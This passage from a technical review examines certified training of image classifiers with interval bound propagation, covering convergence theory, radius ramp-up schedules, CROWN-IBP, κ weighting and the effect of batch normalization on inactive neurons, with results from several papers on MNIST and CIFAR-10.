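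The experiment agrees with the theorem only in direction. MNIST has 11,379 training images of these two digits, with 784 pixels each. If we leave out the constants and take a generous λ₀ of 400, the largest radius the theorem permits is below 10⁻¹⁸, and the width it requires is above 10³⁰. Both tested radii exceed that radius limit by at least fifteen orders of magnitude, yet training at 0.04 still certified most images. The condition is sufficient for success but evidently far from necessary, so we cannot infer the failures at 0.1 or 0.2 from it.

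### Whether the proof supports a ramp-up

The theorem covers only training at a fixed, very small radius. It does not establish whether a solution found at that radius carries over to a larger radius, and Wang and colleagues leave the effect of a radius schedule to future work.

The convergence proofs' own inequalities limit how much a ramp-up could extend the guarantee. If no weight vector moves further than R, no hidden neuron's bound can change by more than (1 + ε)√d × R, and the bound on the margin can rise by at most √m times that amount. The margin bound starts about 0.4dε√m too low for certification. In a wide network, certification at the final radius therefore requires ε to be at most about 2.5R/√d, whatever the schedule. For the two MNIST digits this limit is below 10⁻¹¹, so a ramp-up could extend the guarantee by several orders of magnitude and the certified radius would still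 be too small to be useful in practice.

The convergence proofs do not cover ramp-ups at ordinary radii because they require weights to stay close to their starting values. Practical IBP training moves the weights far enough to turn loose bounds into tight ones, and a proof for this setting would have to track them through that change. For now, the argument for raising the radius gradually is based on experiments.

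*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves that, for deep linear networks, a small gradient step on the difference between the certified loss at radius ε and the loss at radius zero cannot reduce tightness, to first order. This holds at every radius, provided that tightness is the same for every input-output pair and that the true output widths respond sufficiently less to weight changes than the IBP widths do. The theorem covers only the direction of a step and does not show that training converges. The same paper summarizes the result of Wang and colleagues as convergence for sufficiently wide networks, which omits the condition on the radius.

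### The distance from practical networks

| | Convergence theorem | Typical CNN-7 run on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained layers | 1 | 7 |
| Classes | 2 | 10 |
| Batch normalization | None | After every hidden layer |
| Optimizer | Gradient flow | Adam |
| Radius | Fixed, below 10⁻¹⁸ in the MNIST example | Raised from 0 to 8/255, about 0.03 |
| Width | Above 10³⁰ in the MNIST example | 512 neurons in the hidden fully connected layer |

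Besides changing the problem's scale, batch normalization makes each image's bounds depend on the clean values of the other images in the batch, so the formula for H no longer applies. Additional layers also raise the initial loss, so the proof must show that training reduces a larger loss.

The argument also fails with IBP initialization, which would make the output weights about 1/m in size instead of 1/√m. This stops the starting loss from growing with width, but it also shrinks the gradients, so training takes proportionally longer. The proof's bound on how far the weights move then no longer falls as the network widens, so the proof cannot show that they stay within R.

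Width has had small effects in practical networks. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, doubling the width of CNN-7 raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.85% to 56.18% at radius 2/255 but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255. These are test accuracies for networks trained with a ramp-up and certified with a stronger verifier, so they don't test the theorem, but they give no sign that width compensates for a large radius.

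Later theory has mostly addressed related problems. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that gradient descent on a ReLU network with two hidden neurons approaches the most robust margin only at the rate 1/ln(t), but the training it studies does not use a certified loss. *FullCert* (2024) and *MIBP-Cert* (2024) analyse exploding intervals during training, but these intervals bound the weights and arise because an attacker may have altered the training data. Their errors accumulate from one update to the next, whereas in IBP training the weights are ordinary numbers and each step computes new intervals from them.

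### Smoothness of the loss as the radius rises

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined how the certified loss behaves during an actual ramp-up in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*. They compared IBP with two methods that use tighter bounds. CAP bounds every unstable ReLU between two sloping lines, while CROWN-IBP uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and sloping lines only for the final bound. Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ten epochs of warm-up, then raised the radius linearly to 8/255 over 120 epochs.

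During the ramp-up, the experiments measured how much the loss varied along the gradient direction and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. For IBP, the variation in the loss stayed small throughout. Gradients were unstable early in the ramp-up for CAP and in the middle for CROWN-IBP. IBP also began with the highest loss of the three and ended with the lowest.

Separate runs at different final radii show the same reversal in certified accuracy, here for the smaller of their two networks, with each method certified by its own bounds:

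| Final radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% |
| 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to the rougher loss of the tighter methods, which leaves training stuck at weights suited to a small radius. Smoothness alone is not enough, though, since a variant of CROWN-IBP with a smoother loss but looser bounds performed worse.

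They also prove when a step taken at the current radius reduces the loss at the final radius. For suitable step sizes,

new final-radius loss ≤ old final-radius loss × (1 − μ cos²φ / (2h)).

Here φ is the angle between the gradients at the current and final radii, h measures the curvature of the final-radius loss along the step, and μ is a positive number that relates the size of the gradient to the loss. The formula comes closer to justifying ramp-ups than the convergence theorem does, because it connects training at one radius with the loss at another. Early steps help if the two gradients point in similar directions and the curvature is low. But Lee and colleagues focus on curvature rather than the angle, and they measure it at the current radius, whereas the formula requires the curvature at the final one.

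Two later papers support the finding that IBP's loss is well behaved. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) plotted the losses of several bounding methods for a small convolutional network and found that only IBP's was continuous and smooth. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) shows that the margin certified by IBP changes continuously and monotonically with the radius in feed-forward networks with ReLU and similar functions. A sufficiently small increase in the radius therefore raises the loss only slightly, but that increase may have to be tiny. In the untrained two-layer network with 80,000 neurons, raising the radius by 0.001 lowers the bound on the margin by about 88.

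## Comparisons of schedules that raise the perturbation radius

Researchers have chosen their ramp-ups by experiment because no theorem establishes how fast the radius can rise in a practical network. The first ramp-ups on CIFAR-10 lasted more than a thousand epochs. By 2021, plain IBP reached a similar certified accuracy with a ramp-up of 80 epochs, although several other settings had also changed.

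### The ramp-up as a procedure

In a linear ramp-up, the training code works out before each weight update what fraction s of the ramp has passed, and sets

- radius = s × final radius
- κ = 1 − s × (1 − final κ).

Each update therefore starts from weights that have already adapted to a slightly smaller box.

Gowal and colleagues lower κ from 1 to 1/2, a final value they found to work well on all four of their image datasets. They report that lowering κ slowly produces networks with higher clean accuracy, but they call raising the radius slowly "necessary". The MNIST runs in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that never exceeded 11.35% accuracy without a ramp-up support the claim about the radius.

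The two schedules reinforce each other. Halfway to 8/255, the radius is 4/255 and κ is 0.75, so the certified loss has a weight of 1/4 instead of its final 1/2. This weight is proportional to s, the fraction of the ramp-up completed. For fixed network weights and a small radius, the certified loss exceeds the ordinary loss by an amount roughly proportional to the radius, and therefore also to s. The pressure to tighten the bounds thus grows roughly like s². A tenth of the way through the ramp-up, it is at about 1% of its final strength, compared with about 10% if κ were fixed at 1/2 from the start.

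### Tighter bounds early in the ramp-up

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) keep the linear ramp-up but change the bounds used during it. They argue that IBP training is unstable because the initial interval bounds are so loose that the optimizer has difficulty reducing the certified loss at all. Their method, CROWN-IBP, starts with tighter bounds and gradually moves to plain IBP.

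The method first runs IBP forward to get an interval from l to u for the input h of every hidden neuron. It then works backward from the gap between two scores. For each unstable neuron, the method replaces the ReLU with one of two straight lines, whichever makes the gap smaller:

- the upper line, u(h − l)/(u − l)
- the lower line, which is h if u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise.

Once the bound reaches the input, it is a linear function of the pixels, so its minimum over the box is easy to compute. Contributions of opposite sign from the same pixel cancel before the method takes that minimum. Plain IBP does not allow this cancellation.

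In the small example network at radius 0.1, this difference decides the result. The gap is z₁ − z₂ + 0.1, where the first neuron is active and the second is unstable, with an input between −0.1 and 0.3. The upper line for the second neuron is 0.75h₂ + 0.075. Substituting it, and writing h₁ and h₂ in terms of the inputs, gives

gap ≥ 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.625.

At the centre of the box, (0.6, 0.3), the right-hand side is 0.25. Moving each input by up to 0.1 lowers it by at most 0.2, so the bound is 0.05, while the true smallest gap is 0.1. CROWN-IBP therefore certifies this input, but plain IBP does not because its bound is −0.1.

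A weight β mixes the two bounds before they enter the cross-entropy:

bound = β × (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) × (IBP bound).

Both are valid lower bounds on the gap, so their weighted average is valid too. During the ramp-up, β falls linearly from 1 to 0. If the weights and the radius stayed the same, the bound in the example would fall from 0.05 to −0.1 and the certified loss would rise from 0.67 to 0.74, but the weights adapt during training. Zhang and colleagues plotted the average difference between the two bounds during training and found that it was large at the start of the ramp-up and close to zero by the end.

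The backward pass takes about as much compute as one forward pass per class, so the added compute is manageable with ten classes but large with 200. After the ramp-up, β is zero and training takes the same compute as plain IBP.

Zhang and colleagues gave up the tighter bound partly because they observed that training purely on sloping-line bounds, as the CAP method does, restrains the weights too much at large radii. When they raised the radius from 0 to 0.3 on MNIST, the weights of one convolutional layer stopped growing under CAP and began to shrink at about 0.2, while the certified error climbed. Under CROWN-IBP, the same layer's weights kept growing.

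The second reason is that a network trained with IBP adapts specifically to interval bounds. For a four-layer network trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 26.66% of the test images, the full CROWN method 17.32% and CAP 8.56%. Sloping lines can be worse than intervals because the lower line for an unstable neuron may run below zero, while the interval bound stops at zero. In the example network, the lower line for the second neuron goes down to −0.1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

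Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where linear relaxation methods do better than IBP.

### What κ changes

Zhang and colleagues trained the large network of Gowal and colleagues for 3,200 epochs with both methods and three schedules for κ. The results for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, certified with interval bounds, were:

| κ during the ramp-up | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | CROWN-IBP, clean | CROWN-IBP, certified |
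|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 40.59% | 28.78% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| From 1 to 0.5 | 50.99% | 27.32% | 54.53% | 30.45% |
| From 1 to 0 | 41.57% | 29.19% | 44.73% | 32.24% |

With the same κ schedule, CROWN-IBP has certified accuracy 3.1 to 4.3 points higher than IBP. For plain IBP, ending κ at 0.5 instead of 0 raises clean accuracy by 9.4 points and lowers certified accuracy by 1.9 points.

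To separate the effects of the starting and final values of κ, Zhang and colleagues trained 33 more networks with each method, pairing each of three final values with eleven starting values. The final value largely determined the balance between clean and certified accuracy, while the starting value had a minor effect. They recommend lowering κ from 1 to 0 as a safe default. Keeping κ at 0 throughout can give the best certified accuracy with CROWN-IBP, but it makes plain IBP harder to train because the ordinary loss no longer stabilizes training.

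### Stability across ramp-up lengths

Because a good result on one large network does not show that a schedule is reliable, Zhang and colleagues designed 18 small and medium networks for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10, all small enough to train on one graphics card within a few hours. They varied the ramp-up length from 10 to 60 epochs on MNIST and from 30 to 120 on CIFAR-10, and compared the best, median and worst certified accuracy across the eight medium networks for each dataset.

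With κ at 0 and a short ramp-up, plain IBP failed to converge reliably on all the networks. CROWN-IBP did better at every ramp-up length, and it often improved most on the worst network, where IBP training had gone wrong. The experiment supports the idea that loose early bounds cause the instability, because it changes those bounds while keeping the network and the radius schedule the same.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the ramp-up itself, because the networks with the steepest ramp-ups also had the least training. On CIFAR-10, training began with ten epochs of warm-up, and the learning rate halved every ten epochs after the ramp-up. Because Adam's steps shrink with the learning rate, the full-radius phase, however long, amounts to at most about 20 epochs at the initial rate. A run with a 30-epoch ramp-up thus received the equivalent of about 60 epochs of training, and a run with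 a 120-epoch ramp-up about 150.

The MNIST experiments have a similar measurement problem. Zhang and colleagues tried a schedule of 200 epochs instead of the original 100 and found that plain IBP became worse by one or two points, while CROWN-IBP improved from 87.16% to 87.94% at radius 0.4. The ramp-up grew from about 17 epochs to 50. But the batch size also grew from 100 images to 256, so the number of weight updates in the ramp-up rose only from 10,000 to about 11,700, and the total fell from 60,000 to about 47,000. The initial learning rate was also halved. IBP may have suffered from having fewer and smaller updates, so the result is not good evidence that a longer ramp-up harms it.

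### A ramp-up with a slow start

A linear ramp-up makes its largest relative increases in the radius at the beginning, when the bounds are loosest. Shi and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, a software library for computing bounds on networks, for their smoothed schedule, which raises the radius exponentially for the first quarter and then linearly.

They describe the curve only in words. A strict exponential cannot start from zero, but a power of s can. One curve that fits the description uses a fourth power for the first quarter and then continues along a straight line with the same slope:

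- radius = final radius × (4s)⁴/13, for s up to 1/4
- radius = final radius × (16s − 3)/13, for s from 1/4 to 1.

The number 13 follows from the requirement that the two pieces meet smoothly and reach the final radius at s = 1. For an 80-epoch ramp-up to 8/255, the curve gives these values, in units of 1/255:

| Epoch of the ramp-up | Linear | Slow start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
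| 20 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 3.08 |
| 60 | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| 80 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The two schedules differ most in the first epochs. With default weights and no batch normalization, an untrained CNN-7 has manageable bounds only at radii tens of thousands of times smaller than 8/255. At Shi and colleagues' batch size of 128, an 80-epoch ramp-up has about 31,000 weight updates. If the radius changes with every update, a linear ramp-up exceeds those radii after the first few updates, while the fourth-power curve stays within them for more than three epochs. The comparison is rough because an epoch of warm-up has already changed the weights, but it explains why a slow start could matter more than the total length.

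Shi and colleagues do not test this curve against a linear one, but some indirect evidence suggests that their setup is more stable than earlier ones. They trained plain IBP with default initial weights, no batch normalization and no ordinary loss (κ = 0), using a ramp-up of only 20 epochs. Over five repeats, certified accuracy at 8/255 was 29.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. Zhang and colleagues saw failures with κ = 0 and somewhat longer ramp-ups. The slow start may explain the difference, but so may Shi and colleagues' gradient clipping or their different network.

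### The long schedules of 2018 to 2020

Before 2021, the best published results for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 came from runs of thousands of epochs. The 2020 result in this table comes from Xu and colleagues, who sped up CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of the gap for each class. Shi and colleagues report their figures and estimate the training time of all three methods in hours on one graphics card.

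| | Epochs | Warm-up and ramp-up | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, IBP | 3,200 | 160 + 1,600 | 49.49% | 31.56% | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CROWN-IBP | 3,200 | 320 + 1,600 | 45.98% | 33.06% | 101 |
| Xu and colleagues, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 900 together | 46.29% | 33.38% | 58 |

The three certified accuracies rise in order of publication, but the differences between them say little about the schedules or the bounds.

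Adversarial training distorts the comparison most. Zhang and colleagues learned from the original team that the 31.56% required an additional loss on images found by PGD attacks. Without it, IBP certified 26.48%. The additional loss therefore added about five percentage points, more than three times the difference between the first two rows. Gowal and Stanforth, two members of the original team, also co-wrote the CROWN-IBP paper, which makes this correction credible. In the comparison that used the same code and no such loss, CROWN-IBP's advantage over IBP was at least three points instead of 1.5.

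Training runs with the same number of epochs can also differ in the number of weight updates. Zhang and colleagues used smaller batches because their hardware had less memory, and lowered the learning rate later. These changes alone raised plain IBP from 26.48% to 27.32% at the same κ schedule. With batches of 1,024 images, 3,200 epochs contain about 156,000 updates, compared with 100,000 in the original run. The ramp-up lasted 1,600 epochs in both runs, so its length in epochs cannot explain the gain, but it contained over 50% more updates in the run with smaller batches.

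The networks also differ. Shi and colleagues point out that earlier work applied batch normalization to only some layers of some networks. For example, the CNN-7 used by Xu and colleagues had no batch normalization after the hidden fully connected layer.

The choice of verifier distorts comparisons mainly at 2/255. Zhang and colleagues reported that certified accuracy rose from 44.12% for the original IBP network to 53.97% for CROWN-IBP, but they quoted the interval-bound result for the first network and certified the second with CROWN-IBP bounds. A complete solver had certified 50.02% for the same IBP network, so more than half of the gain could come from the verifier. The exact share is unknown because a complete solver might also raise the CROWN-IBP result.

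### Longer runs with the same code

Shi and colleagues removed most of these differences by training the same networks with the same code on two schedules. Their standard schedule lasts 160 epochs, with 80 of ramp-up, and the short one lasts 70, with 20 of ramp-up and 49 at full radius. For plain IBP on CNN-7 with batch normalization after every hidden layer, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 30.12% on the short schedule to 32.99% on the long one, and clean accuracy rose from 41.28% to 46.20%. Each run was repeated five times, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.29 points in certified accuracy, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

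Two larger residual networks, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, gained 2.3 and 2.9 points from the same change. The full recipe that Shi and colleagues propose gained a similar 3.2 points on CNN-7. How much a longer schedule helps depends on batch normalization, though:

| Batch normalization in CNN-7 | 70 epochs | 160 epochs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.82% | 30.57% | 0.75 |
| After convolutions only | 28.88% | 30.79% | 1.91 |
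| After every hidden layer | 30.12% | 32.99% | 2.87 |

Without batch normalization, training for more than twice as many epochs improved results by less than one point. This casts some doubt on the idea that the early networks needed thousands of epochs mainly because their bounds started out loose. They may also have needed that many because each additional epoch improved them so little.

The experiment does not show that the longer ramp-up caused the gain, because the total length, the time at full radius and the learning rate schedule also changed. The learning rate fell to a fifth of its previous value after epochs 50 and 60 in the short run, and after epochs 120 and 140 in the long run. If each epoch is weighted by its learning rate relative to the initial one, the full-radius phase grew from about 31 epochs to 44, while the ramp-up grew from 20 to 80. Most of the additional training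 therefore took place during the ramp-up, and it could have helped either because the radius rose more slowly or because the network trained for longer. A 160-epoch run with a 20-epoch ramp-up would have distinguished these explanations, but Shi and colleagues do not report one for CIFAR-10.

They did hold the total fixed on TinyImageNet, at radius 1/255. Each run lasted 80 epochs, with a ramp-up of either 10 or 20. For plain IBP, doubling the ramp-up hardly changed certified accuracy:

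| Network | 10-epoch ramp-up | 20-epoch ramp-up |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 17.08% | 17.16% |
| Wide-ResNet | 17.00% | 16.83% |
| ResNeXt | 12.85% | 12.90% |

Clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.8 points in each case. This is the cleaner test of ramp-up length, and it shows no sign that a slower rise improves certification. It is limited evidence about CIFAR-10, because the final radius is only an eighth as large and the ramp-up lengths differ by a factor of two rather than four. Shi and colleagues also give no standard deviations for these runs, so an effect of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed.

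These results, together with the MNIST runs that collapsed when the radius did not rise gradually, suggest that some ramp-up is essential at large radii but that lengthening it has quickly diminishing benefits. Automated searches in 2026 varied both the ramp-up length and κ.

The short schedules also reversed the ranking of IBP and CROWN-IBP. Zhang and colleagues had measured an advantage of at least three points for CROWN-IBP with 3,200 epochs of training. In Shi and colleagues' code, with full batch normalization and loss fusion, CROWN-IBP certified 28.71% after 70 epochs and 30.33% after 160, both below plain IBP. Shi and colleagues found that loss fusion tends to need longer schedules. In a separate 160-epoch test without loss fusion, CROWN-IBP reached 33.07%, practically the same as plain IBP's 32.99%.

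Batch normalization and tighter early bounds may address the same difficulty, so that a network with one gains little from the other. The slow start could also contribute, because Shi and colleagues tied the mixture of bounds to the radius. If β equals 1 minus the ratio of the current radius to the final one, then a quarter of the way through the ramp-up it would still be about 0.92 on the curve above, compared with 0.75 on a linear schedule. No experiment has separated these explanations.

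### Training beyond the test radius

Gowal and colleagues proposed continuing the ramp-up past the test radius and reported that the resulting networks generalize better. On MNIST, they trained networks at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and, for each test radius, kept the one with the highest certified accuracy. The best result at 0.1 came from training at 0.2, and the best results at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all came from training at 0.4. They chose the training radius using the test images, so their figures may be slightly optimistic.

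Any image that is certifiably robust at one radius is also certifiably robust at every smaller one, so a network trained at 0.4 has an advantage when tested at 0.3. With interval bounds, the network trained at 0.4 certified 84.99% of MNIST test images at 0.4, 91.79% at 0.3 and 95.47% at 0.2. Its clean accuracy was 98.34%, only slightly below the 98.94% of the network trained at 0.2.

Sources disagree about the radius the original team used to train on CIFAR-10. The conference paper describes training and testing at the same radius. Zhang and colleagues write that the team trained at 1.1 times the test radius, which the paper does not mention, and they used the same factor in their own long runs. Shi and colleagues saw little benefit from this factor on CIFAR-10 but kept the larger training radii on MNIST, using 0.2 for tests at 0.1 and 0.4 for tests at 0.3.

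Overfitting probably explains why the results differ between the datasets. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested at the same radius, both IBP and CROWN-IBP overfitted the MNIST training images at small radii. Training at a larger radius counteracts this by making the task harder. They suggest penalizing large weights as an alternative. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the networks certify only about a third of the test images, and the task is already hard enough that overfitting is less of a concern. The training radius was also raised by only 10% on CIFAR-10, compared with a third or more on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 result does not rule out an effect from a larger increase.

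## Measurements of inactive neurons and the effect of batch normalization

Shi and colleagues counted the active, inactive and unstable neurons in CNN-7 during training. Plain IBP training without batch normalization left most neurons inactive. Adding batch normalization reduced this imbalance and raised certified accuracy, although it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the better balance.

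### Why the certified loss favours inactive neurons

An inactive neuron passes on an interval of zero width, an active neuron passes on its whole interval, and an unstable neuron passes on part of its interval. Every neuron in the next layer adds up the widths it receives, so inactive neurons keep the intervals in all later layers narrower.

Switching a neuron off can therefore lower the certified loss even if the neuron helps with classification. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer of a two-class network adds its output to the score of class A. Its clean input is 0.2 for one image of class A and −0.2 for one image of class B, so it separates the two correctly. For simplicity, assume the rest of the network contributes zero to the gap for both images. The radius in this table is the radius of the neuron's input interval.

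| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 | Neuron switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input interval, image of A | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 | below zero |
| Input interval, image of B | −0.3 to −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.1 | below zero |
| Bound on the gap, image of A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bound on the gap, image of B | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Mean ordinary loss | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.693 |
| Mean certified loss | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.693 |

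At radius 0.1, the neuron lowers both losses. At radius 0.3, it still lowers the ordinary loss but raises the certified loss. IBP uses the neuron's worst output for each image, which is 0 for the image of A and 0.1 for the image of B.

The gradients work in the same direction, because the certified loss can lower an unstable neuron's value but never raise it. At radius 0.3, only the image of B gives the neuron a gradient, which lowers its value. At radius 0.1, only the image of A gives it a gradient, which raises the lower bound.

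Giving the ordinary loss some weight protects such neurons from being switched off. In the example at radius 0.3, keeping the neuron gives the lower mixed loss if κ is above 0.35, while switching it off is better if κ is zero.

Shi and colleagues say that inactive neurons reduce the network's capacity and block gradients. A neuron that is inactive for an image contributes nothing to that image's scores, and its incoming weights receive no gradient from that image. If it is inactive for every training image, those weights receive no gradient from the loss, and the neuron can become active again only if changes in earlier layers happen to raise its input.

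### Neuron states during training

At the start of training, the intervals are so wide that almost every neuron is unstable. As the intervals narrow, most neurons become either active or inactive. Shi and colleagues found that plain IBP produces far more inactive neurons than active ones in CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, and that shorter ramp-ups make the imbalance worse.

The example neuron suggests why the ramp-up matters. While the radius is small, useful neurons are active for some images and receive gradients that raise their lower bounds. If the radius then grows slowly, the gradients can move these bounds away from zero, but if it grows quickly, the bounds fall below zero first and the gradients disappear. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

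The bias should be weaker with CROWN-IBP, whose linear bounds preserve the exact relation between an active neuron's input and output. Shi and colleagues report that about 19% of neurons were active after CROWN-IBP training without a regularizer, more than in their improved IBP network in the same setting.

These counts depend on the image, so an inactive share of 90% does not mean that 90% of the neurons are useless. The share would be the same if every neuron responded to a different tenth of the images. Shi and colleagues did not report how many neurons were inactive on all of the images, which would be a better measure of lost capacity.

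### How batch normalization changes an interval

Batch normalization first computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's values over a batch of images. In a convolution, it computes them over all positions of a channel as well. Shi and colleagues compute both from unperturbed images and apply them to the two interval bounds:

- new lower bound = a × (old lower bound − μ)/σ + b
- new upper bound = a × (old upper bound − μ)/σ + b.

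Training adjusts the scale a and the shift b. If a is negative, the two bounds swap. Batch normalization multiplies the interval width by |a|/σ, where σ is the clean standard deviation, so with a = 1 the interval widens whenever σ is below 1.

Suppose a neuron has a clean mean of −0.3 and a clean standard deviation of 0.2, with a = 1 and b = 0. For one image, its input interval runs from −0.5 to −0.1.

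| Operation | Interval | Width | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 to −0.1 | 0.4 | Inactive |
| Centring only (subtract μ) | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.4 | Unstable |
| Scaling only (divide by σ) | −2.5 to −0.5 | 2.0 | Inactive |
| Both | −1.0 to 1.0 | 2.0 | Unstable |

For another image, the two operations together change the interval from [−0.2, 0.2] to [0.5, 2.5], so the neuron goes from unstable to active.

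Batch normalization subtracts the batch mean, so a neuron's clean values cannot all be negative across the batch before the learned shift b is added. Lowering the layer's own bias has no effect, because the mean falls by the same amount. Training can still make a neuron inactive by lowering b, so batch normalization weakens the tendency toward inactive neurons but does not remove it.

Scaling cannot directly change a neuron's state, because dividing by a positive number preserves the signs of both bounds. But it stops training from narrowing the intervals simply by shrinking a layer's weights, because the normalized bounds barely depend on the weights' scale.

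### Centring and scaling tested separately

Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 for 160 epochs with each operation switched on or off. The unstable share in this table is 100% minus the two shares they report.

| Normalization | Active | Inactive | Unstable | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4% | 90.6% | 2.1% | 42.6% | 30.1% |
| Centring only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 1.8% | 44.6% | 31.9% |
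| Scaling only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 2.7% | 45.6% | 32.2% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 2.8% | 48.3% | 34.4% |

Centring alone raises certified accuracy by 1.8 points, scaling alone by 2.1, and both together by 4.3, roughly the sum of the two. The standard deviations are at most 0.46 points, so the gains are clear, but the difference between centring and scaling is too small to rank them.

The last row matches the result of Shi and colleagues' full recipe, so all four networks evidently had IBP initialization and the warm-up regularizers, including one that balances neuron states. Without normalization, these additions did not improve certified accuracy, which was 30.1% with them and 30.57% with plain IBP.

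Centring affects the neuron counts by moving intervals toward zero. Scaling must work indirectly. Shi and colleagues suggest that scaling makes the network easier to optimize, so training relies less on switching neurons off to reduce the certified loss.

Active neurons and certified accuracy rise together in this experiment, but this does not show that better balance causes the higher accuracy. Normalization also changes the size of the gradients and how quickly each layer learns. Part of the benefit of scaling may come from restoring the clean signal, which IBP initialization shrinks.

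Results for CROWN-IBP also suggest that the balance between active and inactive neurons is only part of the explanation. Shi and colleagues consider the imbalance less serious in CROWN-IBP, yet adding batch normalization raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point without loss fusion and about seven with loss fusion. A regularizer that changes the balance while leaving batch normalization in place tests the effect of balance more directly.

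### Activation sparsity in certified networks

Most neurons are inactive for a typical image even without certified training, so an even split between active and inactive neurons is the wrong standard for judging these counts. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that retrains certified methods in one code base, reports the share of neurons that a clean image activates. In CNN-7 after ordinary training, this share was 43.0% on MNIST and 35.8% on CIFAR-10.

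This measure counts an unstable neuron if its clean value is positive. In Shi and colleagues' fully normalized network, the corresponding share must therefore be between 21.3% (active neurons only) and 24.1% (active and all unstable neurons), about a third to two fifths below the ordinary network. Without normalization, the share is between 7.4% and 9.4%, at least 70% below the ordinary network. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different training settings, but normalization appears to remove a large part of the excess sparsity.

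The share of active neurons also gives a rough estimate of how far training uses the learned shift to switch neurons off. If the normalized values followed a normal distribution, half of them would be positive without a shift. An active share of 21% to 24% would then require a downward shift of 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 in the ordinary network.

Mao and colleagues found that more active neurons do not always mean better results. They compared IBP with two later methods. TAPS propagates intervals through the first part of a network and uses an attack on the rest, while MTL-IBP adds an adversarial loss to the certified loss. On MNIST at radius 0.1, both methods activated fewer neurons than IBP but did better:

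| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.37% |

MTL-IBP's gain in certified accuracy is small relative to the variation between repeated runs, but the gains in clean accuracy are clearer. At radius 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than IBP. MTL-IBP had slightly higher clean accuracy, while mean certified accuracy over three runs was nearly the same for all three methods.

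Mao and colleagues conclude that keeping neurons active when the task requires them matters more than the number of active neurons alone. This fits the MNIST results, although the methods differ in other ways that could also explain their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius, which Mao and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem. They suggest improving the early phase of training, because inactive neurons are hard to reactivate later.

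In the benchmark, Mao and colleagues also checked how accurately IBP classifies neuron states, since some neurons that IBP labels as unstable may never change sign within the box. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, they sampled 50 perturbed versions of each image and counted the neurons that switched between zero and positive output. This count gives a lower limit on the true unstable share, and the interval bounds give an upper limit.

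| Training method | Switched in the samples | Unstable according to IBP |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% |

After IBP training, the two limits differ by only 0.3 percentage points, so the interval bounds classify nearly all neurons correctly. For MTL-IBP, the interval bounds may overstate the unstable share by up to a factor of two. The low shares of unstable neurons also make complete verification easier, since the solver splits cases only for these neurons. Active neurons need no case split either, so the preference for inactive neurons comes from the interval loss, not from verification.

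### The data used for the mean and standard deviation

During training, batch normalization can take μ and σ from clean images, attacked images or a running average over earlier batches. At test time both are fixed, so batch normalization is an affine operation and IBP's bounds are valid whichever source was used. The choice can still affect how well the network trains and how many images can be certified.

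For plain IBP, the natural default is to take the batch normalization statistics from the clean batch, as Shi and colleagues do. The choice is less obvious for methods that also use attacked images. For example, CC-IBP, introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), averages the score gaps at an attacked image with IBP's lower bounds and puts the result into the cross-entropy. If the code computes statistics separately for attacked and clean images, a single update effectively involves two slightly different networks.

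Mao and colleagues recommend clean statistics and found two errors in existing implementations:

- Some code splits a batch into parts to save memory and adds up their gradients, but normalizes each part separately. With four parts, the random error in the estimated mean doubles. Mao and colleagues compute the statistics from the full batch first.
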